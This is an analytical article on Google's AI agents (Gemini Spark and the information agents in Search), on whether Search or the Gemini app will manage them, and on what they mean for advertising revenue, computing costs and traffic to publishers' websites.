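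In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data on people's app use after they turned off Web & App Activity, the privacy setting that preceded the new search history setting. Google said the jury had misunderstood how its products work and that it would appeal. It had argued that the data was not linked to anyone's identity. It now makes a similar claim about training data, which it says it disconnects from people's accounts.

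## Whether Search or the Gemini app will manage the agents

On Cheeky Pint, Pichai said that Search and Gemini would overlap in some ways and diverge in others. He didn't say which one people would use to manage their agents. Google has since put agents in both products, and the one that can do the widest range of tasks is in the Gemini app.

### What Gemini Spark does

Gemini Spark is a personal agent inside Google's chat assistant. Google announced it in May 2026, alongside information agents for Search, and at first offered it only to paying subscribers. Google now calls it Tasks, but this section uses the old name to avoid confusion with the tasks themselves.

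The user presses a button marked "Task" and describes a job in ordinary language. According to Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026), Gemini then works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Google reserves for the user's account in its data centres. The work can therefore continue after the user closes their laptop. The user can add instructions at any time. Google designed Spark to ask about ambiguous instructions and get approval before critical steps, such as pressing "Buy".

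Spark can plan meals, manage a calendar and send emails. In the United States it can also phone businesses, compare prices, pay with Google Pay, and sign in to accounts whose passwords the user keeps in Google Password Manager. Signing in may be the most useful of these, because many errands, such as changing a delivery date, start on an account page. It also lets Spark try websites that have no agreement with Google, whereas hotel booking in Search works with only ten partners. But those websites may block Spark, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, asks whether they will let the agent finish its tasks.

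Spark, which had cost $19.99 a month, became free on 17 November in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, according to Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Users can also send Gemini a task by text message or email without opening the app (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*).

Each of Google's agents in Search does a particular job, such as watching for new listings or booking a hotel, while Spark takes on a whole errand and works out the steps. Suppose a dentist's appointment clashes with a school meeting. In principle, Spark could find the clash, phone the dentist, agree a new time and update the calendar. Search can also read a calendar the user has connected and, in some places, phone for an appointment. But Google describes these as separate features, so the user would have to suggest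 the new times and change the calendar entry.

Monitoring is at least more widely available in Search than in the Gemini app. Anyone in a country with AI Mode can set up an information agent for free, including people in Britain, where Google has not announced a free version of Spark.

Each product also has its own list of work in progress, so somebody who uses both has two lists to check. Search shows active information agents in a side panel. In the Gemini app, users follow Spark's tasks in their ordinary chats, and *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) describes a "Scheduled" page that lists current and past tasks. The Gemini version is closer to the manager screen in Antigravity, because it covers many kinds of work and lets the user open a task and redirect it.

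### What Pichai told Decoder

On 26 May, seven weeks after Cheeky Pint, Pichai spoke to Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, on its podcast Decoder. PPC Land (2026) reports that he described Spark as a tab within the Gemini app and as the consumer form of abilities that Google's developers were already using. He said the harness that runs Antigravity's agents was also built into Gemini. Google therefore put its first general agent for the public based on Antigravity's technology in Gemini, even though Pichai had named Antigravity as a model for Search.

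Patel asked whether the search box, Spark and Canvas (the tool that writes small programs for users) should be one product. Pichai agreed that they would converge. He compared them with notebooks, which began in NotebookLM, a separate Google product, and later appeared throughout Gemini. In his view, users shouldn't have to think about which Google product runs a task.

Pichai's "converge" in May is hard to reconcile with his "diverge" in April, unless he was talking about different layers. Search and the Gemini app could look different and still run the same agents. It would then hardly matter where someone started a task, as long as both showed the same list of threads.

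Google has taken some steps in that direction. In October it combined Spark with Gemini's main chat, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*. In November it said that the Gemini app and AI Mode would soon share more information about users' searches. That should save people from repeating themselves, but it would not by itself let them open a Spark task from the search page.

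Google may not have decided internally whether Search or the Gemini app will manage the agents. In a podcast interview, Liz Reid, who runs Search, left open whether AI Mode and Gemini would converge or a third product would replace them, according to an online summary, *5 Things I Learned About The Future Of Search*. The summary is a second-hand account of somebody else's notes, so it is weak evidence of Reid's exact position. That account does fit how Google is organised, because Woodward runs Gemini separately and both executives have a reason to want the agents.

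### Merging the parts of Search

Google has moved faster to combine the parts of Search itself. In May 2026 it introduced a search box that expands for longer questions and accepts pictures, videos and files. GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) describes this as part of a merger of AI with traditional web search. In July, Pichai told investors that people were adopting "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode" (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). After the third-quarter call on 28 October, Haynes described traditional Search as part of the merger too.

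On the October call, Pichai said Google would bring agentic features to Search next, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Search had been watching for flats since June and booking hotels since August, so he probably meant the more general abilities that Spark already had.

He also said, "Agents will operate as a unifying layer across our products", and promised to extend them to Chrome, Android and Google's office software. TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026) quotes the passage. This October plan was broader than the one he described on Cheeky Pint in April, in which Search was to be the manager. The agents were to connect all of Google's products, and Search was one of several places where people would find them.

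Montti (2026), in *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, concluded that this future could marginalize classic Search. That could happen, but merging AI Mode with the results page only determines how Search presents an answer. Google could finish that merger and still have Gemini manage the agents.

### The missing AI Mode buttons

In early November 2026, the AI Mode button disappeared from Google's homepage for some people. About ten days later, the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted screenshots of a results page without the AI Mode tab or the "Ask anything" box, where users can type a follow-up question to an AI Overview. Gabe wondered whether Google was testing the removal of AI Mode altogether.

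In *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, Schwartz (2026) could not reproduce the change and still saw both the tab and the box. Some observers suspected that Google was measuring how the buttons affected its advertising income. Schwartz also offered a more ordinary explanation, that Google has always hidden features from some users to see what happens.

The screenshots show that Google tried pages without these entrances on at least some people, but not how many people, for how long, or what Google learned. The new search box could have made the buttons unnecessary, but that explains the missing follow-up box less well, because that box is one way to turn a search into a conversation.

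Google's other decisions that month make it unlikely that it was preparing to abandon AI Mode. On 19 November Stein announced a homepage sidebar from which users can resume earlier AI Mode conversations, and four days later he announced the connections to Wallet and Drive. The sidebar also brings Search a little closer to a manager screen, though most of the conversations it lists will be finished questions rather than tasks in progress.

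### Reid's plan for a "personal knowledge agent"

In October 2026 Reid gave some Google employees a document on how Search should develop in 2027 and beyond. *Business Insider* covered it on 30 November. Reid's goal is to make Search a "personal knowledge agent". In a separate email to staff, Reid described the change as moving "from primarily finding to also doing".

The plan has three aims, which EconoTimes' *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026) summarises in its title.

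1. Learning. Search would get to know a person's interests, current projects, favourite sources, subscriptions and the other companies' apps they use. It would improve the more they used it.

2. Advising. People would bring it more personal questions about their lives. It would also keep them up to date on their projects "without you having to do any work at all".

3. Acting. "Knowing isn't enough," the document says, and promises to save people time by taking action for them. In EconoTimes' account, these would be tasks the user has approved.

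Reid wrote that this would require AI models that are better at reasoning and planning, as well as material that Google has found hard to obtain, such as textbooks and expert medical content. The agent would also need access to users' apps and preferences. Personal Intelligence already provides some of that access for people who switch it on.

The document names Google's mobile apps as the flagship products, with the hope that they will appeal to young people around the world. A phone suits an agent that sends alerts and requests approval during the day, but comparing ten threads side by side is easier on the large screen where programmers use Antigravity.

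Google also wants AI to drive Discover, its personalised feed of articles, so that people can follow a subject "even if no one has written about the topic before". AI could write a report on a local football league from the scores. It is much less clear where it would get the facts about a planning dispute that no journalist has covered, and readers would have no article to check them against.

This part of the plan fits poorly with Reid's own email. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’* that Reid told staff growth was happening against "a backdrop of shifting user sentiment" and mentioned people's "fatigue with low-quality content". More AI-written articles could make that fatigue worse. Reid evidently knew that people's growing use of AI in Search didn't prove they liked it.

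*Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google declined to comment to *Business Insider*. Schwartz's headline dates the change to 2027, but the plan covers "2027 and beyond" and doesn't specify a launch date, a rollout schedule or who would get the agent. The plan was written to set a direction for employees, so it is good evidence of what the head of Search wants to build. However, companies drop or shrink many such plans, and only excerpts of this one are public.

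### One agent or many

Pichai described a person with many threads running, while Reid's document describes one agent that knows its user well enough to need few instructions. The two designs overlap but would feel quite different to use.

Someone moving house might need a flat, a van and a broadband connection. With an agent manager, they would start three threads, give each one the dates and the budget, and check their progress in a list. They could stop the search for a van if a friend offered to lend them one. With a personal agent, they might only mention the move, and the agent would find the date in an email, remember the budget from last month and begin all three jobs.

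The personal agent needs less supervision, but if it misreads the moving date, it will book both the van and the broadband for the wrong day. Separate threads can confine a mistake to one job. They can also have separate permissions, so that the agent looking for vans can't access the user's email. The personal agent's access is harder to limit because it is meant to have all of its user's information, and a successful prompt injection would let an attacker steal more.

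Google could combine the two. A personal agent could divide the move among several subagents and report back once. Search would then manage the agents itself, and the user might have no screen that shows the separate tasks.

Reid has described both designs in public or to staff. *Google Search Goes Agentic* reports that in May 2026 Reid and Stein promised that people would manage several agents in Search, and that Reid gave the example of one that tracks stock-market trends. In an ACCESS podcast interview, quoted by Haynes in *5 things I learned about the future of search*, Reid said "you can kick off 10 agents and you have limited time", and concluded that many agents would probably end up talking to one another. Reid starts from Pichai's many threads but, because nobody has time to supervise them, ends up closer to the October document.

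Reid's reasoning is sound but incomplete. If ten agents each need a decision, the user or another agent has to make ten decisions. Handing them to another agent saves time, but the user then has to trust that agent to judge when to interrupt.

### Rival agents

By late 2026 Google's largest competitors had agents of their own. Europa Press presents Spark as an alternative to three of them.

| Agent | What it offers | Its maker's main advantage |
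|---|---|---|
| Google's Spark | Errands across email, calendar, phone calls and shopping | Many people already keep their email and calendar with Google |
| OpenAI's Dots | An agent launched together with ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace | ChatGPT is the most used assistant in the United States |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | A proactive agent for businesses and professionals | It concentrates on paid office work |
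| Meta's Muse | An assistant that can make phone calls for the user | Meta owns WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook |

OpenAI is probably the most direct threat to Search, because people already ask ChatGPT questions that they once typed into Google. The measurement company Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo points out that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error. The figures also count prompts of every kind, so they are weak evidence of who leads in delegated tasks.

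Claude Duet could become the place where people manage agents at work without taking many restaurant searches away from Google. But people who spend the day directing agents in one program may also want to use it to plan a holiday.

Meta has no widely used phone operating system like Android, so it depends on Google and Apple to reach people's phones. It has developed Muse Charm, a pocket device that TechSpot says costs $299 and has its own 5G connection. If people carried one, they could give Muse a task without opening anything made by Google, but persuading them to carry a second device will be difficult.

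### An assistant outside Search

People tend to delegate a job where they have been discussing it, which favours the assistants. Someone who has spent half an hour with ChatGPT working out what kind of holiday the family can afford has already explained the budget, the children's ages and the grandmother's bad knee. It is natural to ask ChatGPT to arrange the holiday too, because moving to Search would mean explaining it all again.

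To manage agents in Search, people would also have to change how they use it. For more than twenty years, they have typed a few words into Google, found a page and left. Managing agents requires them to come back, read reports and answer questions. A chat app with a list of past conversations already works that way, which may be one reason Google put Spark in the Gemini app.

A third argument is that another company's assistant could compare Google's travel and shopping services with everybody else's more independently. AI Mode may favour Google's own services, as its links to Google Flights suggest. But OpenAI and Meta also have partners and revenue to protect, and users cannot inspect their agents' choices any more than they can inspect Google's, which weakens the argument.

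*Google Search Goes Agentic* observes that most people have not taken up everyday automation of the OpenClaw kind, so most potential users are still undecided. Google's advantage is that it can reach them through Search, which they can use without installing anything. It can suggest a monitoring task when somebody looks for a flat, and it already has the product listings, maps and connections to booking companies that the agent needs. Pichai also said in October that the number of Search queries was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

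Reach is an advantage, but it mainly gets people to try something once. Book on Google had the same reach and closed for lack of use. Competitors can also contest that reach, because in September 2025 a US federal judge barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. A phone maker can therefore offer a rival's assistant beside Google's.

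The reach argument also supports Google as a company better than it supports Search. The Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by October, up from 650 million a year earlier. Alphabet gave no figure for daily use, and many of those users may only ask an occasional question. Even so, Google can now offer an agent to a very large number of people without the search page. If most people end up directing their agents from the Gemini app, Pichai's prediction about Search will have been wrong, even though Google will have kept its customers.

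## Advertising, computing cost and traffic to websites

Google can offer most of its agents free because advertisers pay for Search. But advertisers pay to reach people who are looking at results, and an agent looks at the results on the user's behalf.

### How a results page makes money

When somebody searches for walking boots, Google runs an automatic auction among advertisers. It ranks their ads by how much each advertiser bids and how useful it expects the ad to be, which includes the chance of a click. The advertiser usually pays only if the person clicks. If 100 people make this search and 10 of them click an ad at $2 a click, Google earns $20, or 20 cents a search, whether or not anybody buys boots.

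Now suppose the same 100 people each ask an agent for the best waterproof boots under $150, and the agent recommends one pair. Nobody has looked at a page of ads, and a shop has no reason to pay $2 for a click by software. Google would have to earn the $20 another way. If 5 of the 100 people bought the recommended boots at $120, a commission of about 3.3% on the $600 of sales would replace it.

If Google took a commission on sales or sold places on the agent's shortlist, it would have a reason to recommend products from shops that pay it. On an ordinary results page, people can skip the ads and read the other results. Someone who receives a single recommendation can't see what the agent rejected, so they could learn from a "Sponsored" label that the recommendation was paid for, but the label wouldn't help them find a better option. Subscriptions would avoid this conflict of interest, but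 Google has been opening its agents to people who don't pay.

### Search revenue since late 2025

Growth in search revenue rose from 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*) to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*), but had fallen to 12% by the third quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue from "Search and other" | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
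| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $63.4 billion | 12% |

On the October earnings call, an analyst asked why faster growth in queries was not producing faster growth in revenue. *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, named exchange rates as the largest cause of the slowdown. The EU had also ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels, which hurt Asian retailers that advertise on Google, and media companies' spending was returning to normal after the football World Cup. Schindler added that the growth of AI Mode also had an effect, "because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", meaning that Google earns less from a query in AI Mode than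 from an ordinary one. He expects the difference to shrink.

Alphabet's quarterly filing helps to separate these causes. Paid clicks on Google's own sites grew by 8% in the third quarter, and the average price of a click rose by 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these explain the 12% rise in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12). Over the first nine months, clicks grew by 11% and the price also rose by 4%, so the slowdown was in clicks. Exchange rates change the dollar value of a click but do not directly affect how many people click, so they are unlikely to explain the slowdown fully.

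Query growth rose to a five-year high while revenue growth slowed, so revenue per query must have fallen or grown more slowly than before. A shift to a format that earns less could explain this, but so could the World Cup and the customs change.

Alphabet combines revenue from ads in Search, Gmail, Maps and Google Play, and it reports no separate revenue for AI Mode or agent tasks. If an information agent sends an alert about boots and the user then clicks an ad for them, Alphabet counts the revenue in the same total as revenue from any other click. Agents could therefore be helping or harming Google's advertising business on a small scale without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

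### Advertisements inside AI Mode

During 2026 Google introduced or tested several kinds of advertising for conversations.

| Format | What the user sees | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text ads | An ad with extra links that fit the conversation | In use by July |
| Direct Offers | A special offer from a brand | Pilot, with Gap, L'Oréal and Chewy among the partners in April |
| Retailer ads | Shops that sell a product AI Mode has recommended | In testing in April |
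| Highlighted Answers | Marked sponsored links inside a list in the answer | In early use by July |
| Multi-turn ads | Ads designed for conversations of several questions | Announced for the United States in October |

In October Schindler also announced that ads in AI Mode would expand into markets outside the United States.

Retailer ads and Highlighted Answers would work differently in an agent. With a retailer ad, AI Mode has already recommended a product, and shops pay only to be the place where the user buys it. An agent could keep that separation between advice and sale. A Highlighted Answer puts a paid link among the recommendations. This is tolerable in a list of six where the other five are unpaid, but an agent that returns only one choice could not show unpaid alternatives beside a paid one.

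Longer questions can help advertisers. Queries in AI Mode are on average three times as long as ordinary ones, and somebody who mentions wide feet, wet hills and a budget has told Google much more than somebody who types "boots". Alphabet (2026), which sells the ads, told investors in July that Gemini could now find relevant ads for long searches that had been difficult to make money from, and had improved its success in showing highly relevant shopping ads by 20%.

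Schindler attributes the lower income to the many AI Mode queries that come early in a purchase, when people are still finding out what they want. Ehsan thinks advertisers may pay less for such queries until Google can show that they lead to sales, and notes that a long answer can leave less room for paid links.

An alert from an information agent would probably reach people at a better time for advertisers than a search does. Someone who has asked to be told when boots drop below $100 is ready to buy when the alert arrives, so one ad in it could be worth more than ads on twenty earlier searches. But alerts are also where ads could most easily lose Google the user's trust, because people expect an alert to contain news.

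### What a repeated task costs

An agent that monitors something uses computing on every check, rather than once like an ordinary query, so its cost adds up quickly. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, launched in December 2025 at $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million tokens written. A token is a fragment of text, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words.

Suppose that each time an agent checks for flats, it reads 20 pages of 750 words each (20,000 tokens in total) and writes 500 tokens about what it found.

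- Reading: 20,000 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = 1 cent
- Writing: 500 × $3 / 1,000,000 = 0.15 cents
- One check: 1.15 cents

A single AI Mode question of the same size would cost 1.15 cents. An agent that checks every hour for 30 days makes 720 checks, which cost $8.28. At $2 a click, Google would need about four ad clicks a month from the user to cover this agent's cost.

Google can avoid most of that cost by using simple software to detect whether a page has changed and having the model read it only when it has. The last column of the table assumes that the model reads the page twice a day and that detecting a change costs almost nothing.

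| Checks per day | Monthly cost if the model reads everything each time | Monthly cost if it reads only after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| 24 | $8.28 | $0.69 |
| 96 (every 15 minutes) | $33.12 | $0.69 |

With this method, the cost depends on how often there is news about the subject, and hardly at all on the number of checks. A busy property market therefore costs much more to follow than a planning dispute. Google can save more by reading each new listing once and using the result for every agent looking for flats in the same town.

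Tasks that an agent carries out for the user have a different cost problem, because at each step the model normally has to process everything it has read and done so far. If each of ten steps adds 5,000 tokens, the model processes 5,000 at the first step, 10,000 at the second and so on up to 50,000 at the tenth, which makes 275,000 in total. At the same price, this input costs about 14 cents. A task with twenty such steps would cost about 53 cents, nearly four times as much. Developers can reduce the cost by storing text the model has already processed, or by giving it a summary of the earlier steps.

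These calculations use the price Google charges customers, which is presumably higher than its own cost of running the model. They leave out the cost of the searches themselves.

### Cheaper models and larger bills

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the monthly cost of the hourly flat search would fall from $8.28 to about 64 cents within a year.

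Google has reported smaller savings. In April 2026 Pichai said the cost of core AI responses in Search had fallen by more than 30% since Google upgraded AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. In July he said an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since the launch. Both sets of figures can be right, because Epoch AI measures the cost of getting the same performance as before, while Google keeps giving Search more capable models. Google also has a strong incentive to spend each saving on a better product. If it ran the flat search every 15 minutes and read three times as many pages, the cost would return to almost $8 a month.

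Alphabet's capital expenditure, which goes mostly on servers and data centres, rose from $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third. To meet its plan for the year, it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). That would bring the year's total to about $195 billion to $205 billion, compared with the $175 billion to $185 billion that Google planned in April.

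In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of the cash its operations brought in. The company covered the difference by selling bonds and new shares. It has also committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases, including chips, servers and electricity.

Google Cloud rents out much of the same equipment, so these sums don't measure the cost of agents in Search. Cloud's revenue doubled in the third quarter. Alphabet doesn't say how much of its computing Search uses, but Search has to compete for it. In July Pichai told investors that demand for Google's models was strong and that "we continue to be supply-constrained". By then, customers who connect their own software to Google's models were using about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

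While the computing shortage lasts, the list price is a fairly good measure of what a free agent costs Google, even if running the model costs less. When Google uses computing to check flats for free, it can't sell that computing to a Cloud customer. This may be one reason Ultra subscribers got information agents first, and why Google is vague about how often the agents check.

### Clicks after an AI Overview

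Many publishers earn money when people visit their pages. The best evidence on how AI affects those visits comes from experiments in which people are randomly assigned to see AI Overview summaries or not, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

In 2026 Agarwal and Sen reported a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), they found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on unpaid results and increased the number of searches that ended without a click. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives figures from what appears to be the same experiment. Clicks on unpaid results fell by 38%, searches without a click rose by 33%, and users reported no greater satisfaction.

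The finding about satisfaction counts against Google's defense that people like AI Overviews. But two weeks is a short time, and people may not notice saving ten seconds on each of several dozen searches.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* studies Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different countries and languages, so the study could compare English articles with the same articles in languages that did not yet have the feature. It estimated that AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to the English articles by about 15%. Many visits to these articles came from searches without an AI Overview, so the effect on searches that did show one was probably larger. The main weakness is that something else, such as the spread of ChatGPT, could have changed for English readers at the same time.

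AI Overviews may not reduce traffic to every site. The Wikipedia study mentions other research in which they increased engagement on Reddit, and suggests that Reddit may be unusual among the sources that Google summarises. A summary of an argument on Reddit may make people want to read the argument itself, rather than answering their question completely as a summary of a Wikipedia article might.

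*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) observed a panel of users without assigning them to groups. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. Users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. These figures match those the Pew Research Center published in July 2025, based on the browsing of 900 US adults.

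The 8% figure is 47% lower than the 15% figure, a somewhat larger difference than the 38% from the experiment. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with the summaries, because Google tends to show an AI Overview for questions with a short answer, and people who ask such questions may click less anyway. For this kind of reason, the researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the gap.

Companies that sell tools to website owners have published larger numbers. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs found a 34.5% reduction in clicks in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. Like the panel study, Ahrefs compared searches with and without AI Overviews, so its figures have the same weakness, and the rise to 58% could partly reflect a change in which searches get a summary. PPC Land also cites an 86% fall in the growth of traffic to 800 UK businesses. Traffic could still be growing after such a fall.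 For example, a site whose traffic had been growing by 10% a year would now be growing by 1.4%.

A publisher's loss depends on how many of its readers come from affected searches. Suppose a local newspaper gets 50,000 visits a month from Google and earns $20 from ads for every thousand visits. If half of those visits come from searches that start to show an AI Overview, and clicks on those searches fall by 38%, the newspaper would lose 9,500 visits and $190 a month. A publisher with a hundred times the traffic would lose $19,000 a month under the same assumptions.

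### Why agents could have a different effect

Someone who reads an AI Overview is looking at a page of links and can click one. An information agent sends its findings to a user who is doing something else, and an agent that completes a booking may leave the user with no reason to read anything. The 38% from the experiment could be far too low for these tasks.

It could also be too high. Somebody following a planning dispute might check the local paper twice and then forget about the dispute for six months. An agent that alerts them to the council's decision could bring them back to read the article, a visit the paper would not otherwise have had. Whether that happens depends mostly on how much of the article the alert reveals.

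Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of volunteers an information agent, asking the other half to follow the same subjects with ordinary searches, and counting the websites each person opened over several months. Two weeks would be too short, because much of an agent's value lies in the visits people would have forgotten to make.

Counting an agent's reading as traffic would not help publishers. AI Mode works largely from Google's index, so a page can contribute to thousands of answers without a similar number of visits to the publisher's site. When an agent does open a live page, it doesn't look at the ads, subscribe or recommend the article to others.

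### Publishers' objections and Pichai's replies

Publishers argue that Google uses their work to make a product that keeps readers away from their sites. In May 2026 Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, said the company had told its teams to plan as if search traffic did not exist. Condé Nast still gets some visitors from Google, but its traffic had fallen by more than it had forecast for three years in a row.

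Nilay Patel raised this with Pichai on Decoder two weeks later. PPC Land reports that Pichai declined to tell such a publisher how to plan, saying that publishers understand their own businesses better than he does. He promised that Google's products would continue to reflect high-quality material. He argued that the decline in search traffic is part of a wider change, since publishers now get readers from many more places than they did ten years ago. He also argued that people are making fewer "bounce clicks", in which they open a page and immediately return to Google, so the remaining clicks are worth more.

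The first argument has some support. The Wikipedia study cites research in which people who started using AI chatbots made fewer traditional searches and visited fewer small websites, a loss that AI Overviews did not cause. But the shift to chatbots can't explain the result of an experiment in which the groups differ by whether AI Overviews appear.

The second argument is plausible. If 30 of every 100 clicks came from people who left at once, a publisher could lose those 30 and keep every real reader. But testing the argument would require Google to publish how many visits longer than, say, 30 seconds it sent to websites before and after it introduced the summaries. In July Pichai instead said that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". AI Mode alone had more than a billion monthly users by then, so two billion clicks a week would average fewer than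 two per user. The number also includes clicks that Google would have sent without AI.

Patel also showed Pichai a search for the best Chromebook. The AI Overview confidently recommended one model, a Reddit thread below it recommended another and a news site recommended a third. Pichai conceded that the result was "probably more opinionated than it should be". An agent would have shown only the first answer, so the user would not have seen the disagreement and would have had no reason to visit the other two sites.

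On 15 October 2026, Google announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Mode and AI Overviews (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). Better links may help people check an answer, but they are unlikely to restore much traffic. In the panel study, people clicked on cited sources in 1% of visits. If clearer links doubled that figure, they would recover one percentage point of the seven-point gap.

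### Control over the use of pages

Patel asked whether YouTube's creators should be able to refuse AI training, as publishers were demanding in court. Pichai pointed to Google-Extended, a setting that lets website owners stop Google from training its Gemini models on their pages. The dispute with publishers is mostly about AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. When publishers began taking legal action in 2025, Google-Extended did not apply to these summaries, because Google treated them as part of Search. A publisher that wanted to stay out of them had to leave Google's results altogether or restrict the short extracts under its links, which makes people less likely to click those links.

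In the United States, Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025. It argues that Google abuses its power over search by making publishers supply material for AI summaries if they want to appear in the results. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews send visitors to a greater variety of sites.

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or giving them a way to opt out and still appear in Search.

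In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google a special legal status that lets the CMA set rules for how the company runs Search. In January 2026, the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews without leaving the search results.

The British approach is probably the best suited to agents, because a regulator can write rules for new features as they appear. A court case about AI Overviews concerns what Google has already done, and people may be using a different product by the time it ends. But the wording of the rules would matter a great deal, because a right to stay out of AI summaries might not cover an agent that uses fifteen reviews of walking boots to choose a pair and quotes none of them.

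A right to refuse also helps some publishers much more than others. If one newspaper withholds its report of a train strike, Google can use another's. The first newspaper then loses its place among the cited sources, and the reader still gets the news. A magazine that spends weeks testing boots has more bargaining power, because Google can't easily find the same results elsewhere.

### Who pays for the pages agents need

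Agents depend on web pages that people keep up to date. Many of those people don't mind if nobody visits. A hotel wants guests, a shop wants to sell boots and a council has a duty to publish planning decisions, so an agent that passes on their information helps them. Reviewers, local newspapers and specialist sites often need visitors because their income comes from ads, subscriptions and commissions from shops they link to. Wikipedia has no ads, but it recruits its volunteers and donors from its visitors.

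If human visits fall far enough, some of these sites will publish less or close. An agent looking for boots would then find fewer independent tests and rely more on shops' own descriptions. Users would find this hard to notice because the agent would still give a confident recommendation. Google would suffer too, but slowly, and it would share the loss with every other company whose agents read the same pages, so no single company has enough reason to pay for them alone.

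Google could pay publishers for what its agents read, but which pages it paid for would matter more than the rate. The newspaper in the earlier example earned 2 cents per visit. If Google paid that amount for every page at every check, the 20 pages in the flat search would cost 40 cents per check, about 35 times as much as running the model. If it paid only for the page behind each alert, eight alerts a week would cost 16 cents. Publishers would then earn as much from an alert based on their page as from a visit, but nothing from reviews that helped the agent decide what to leave out.
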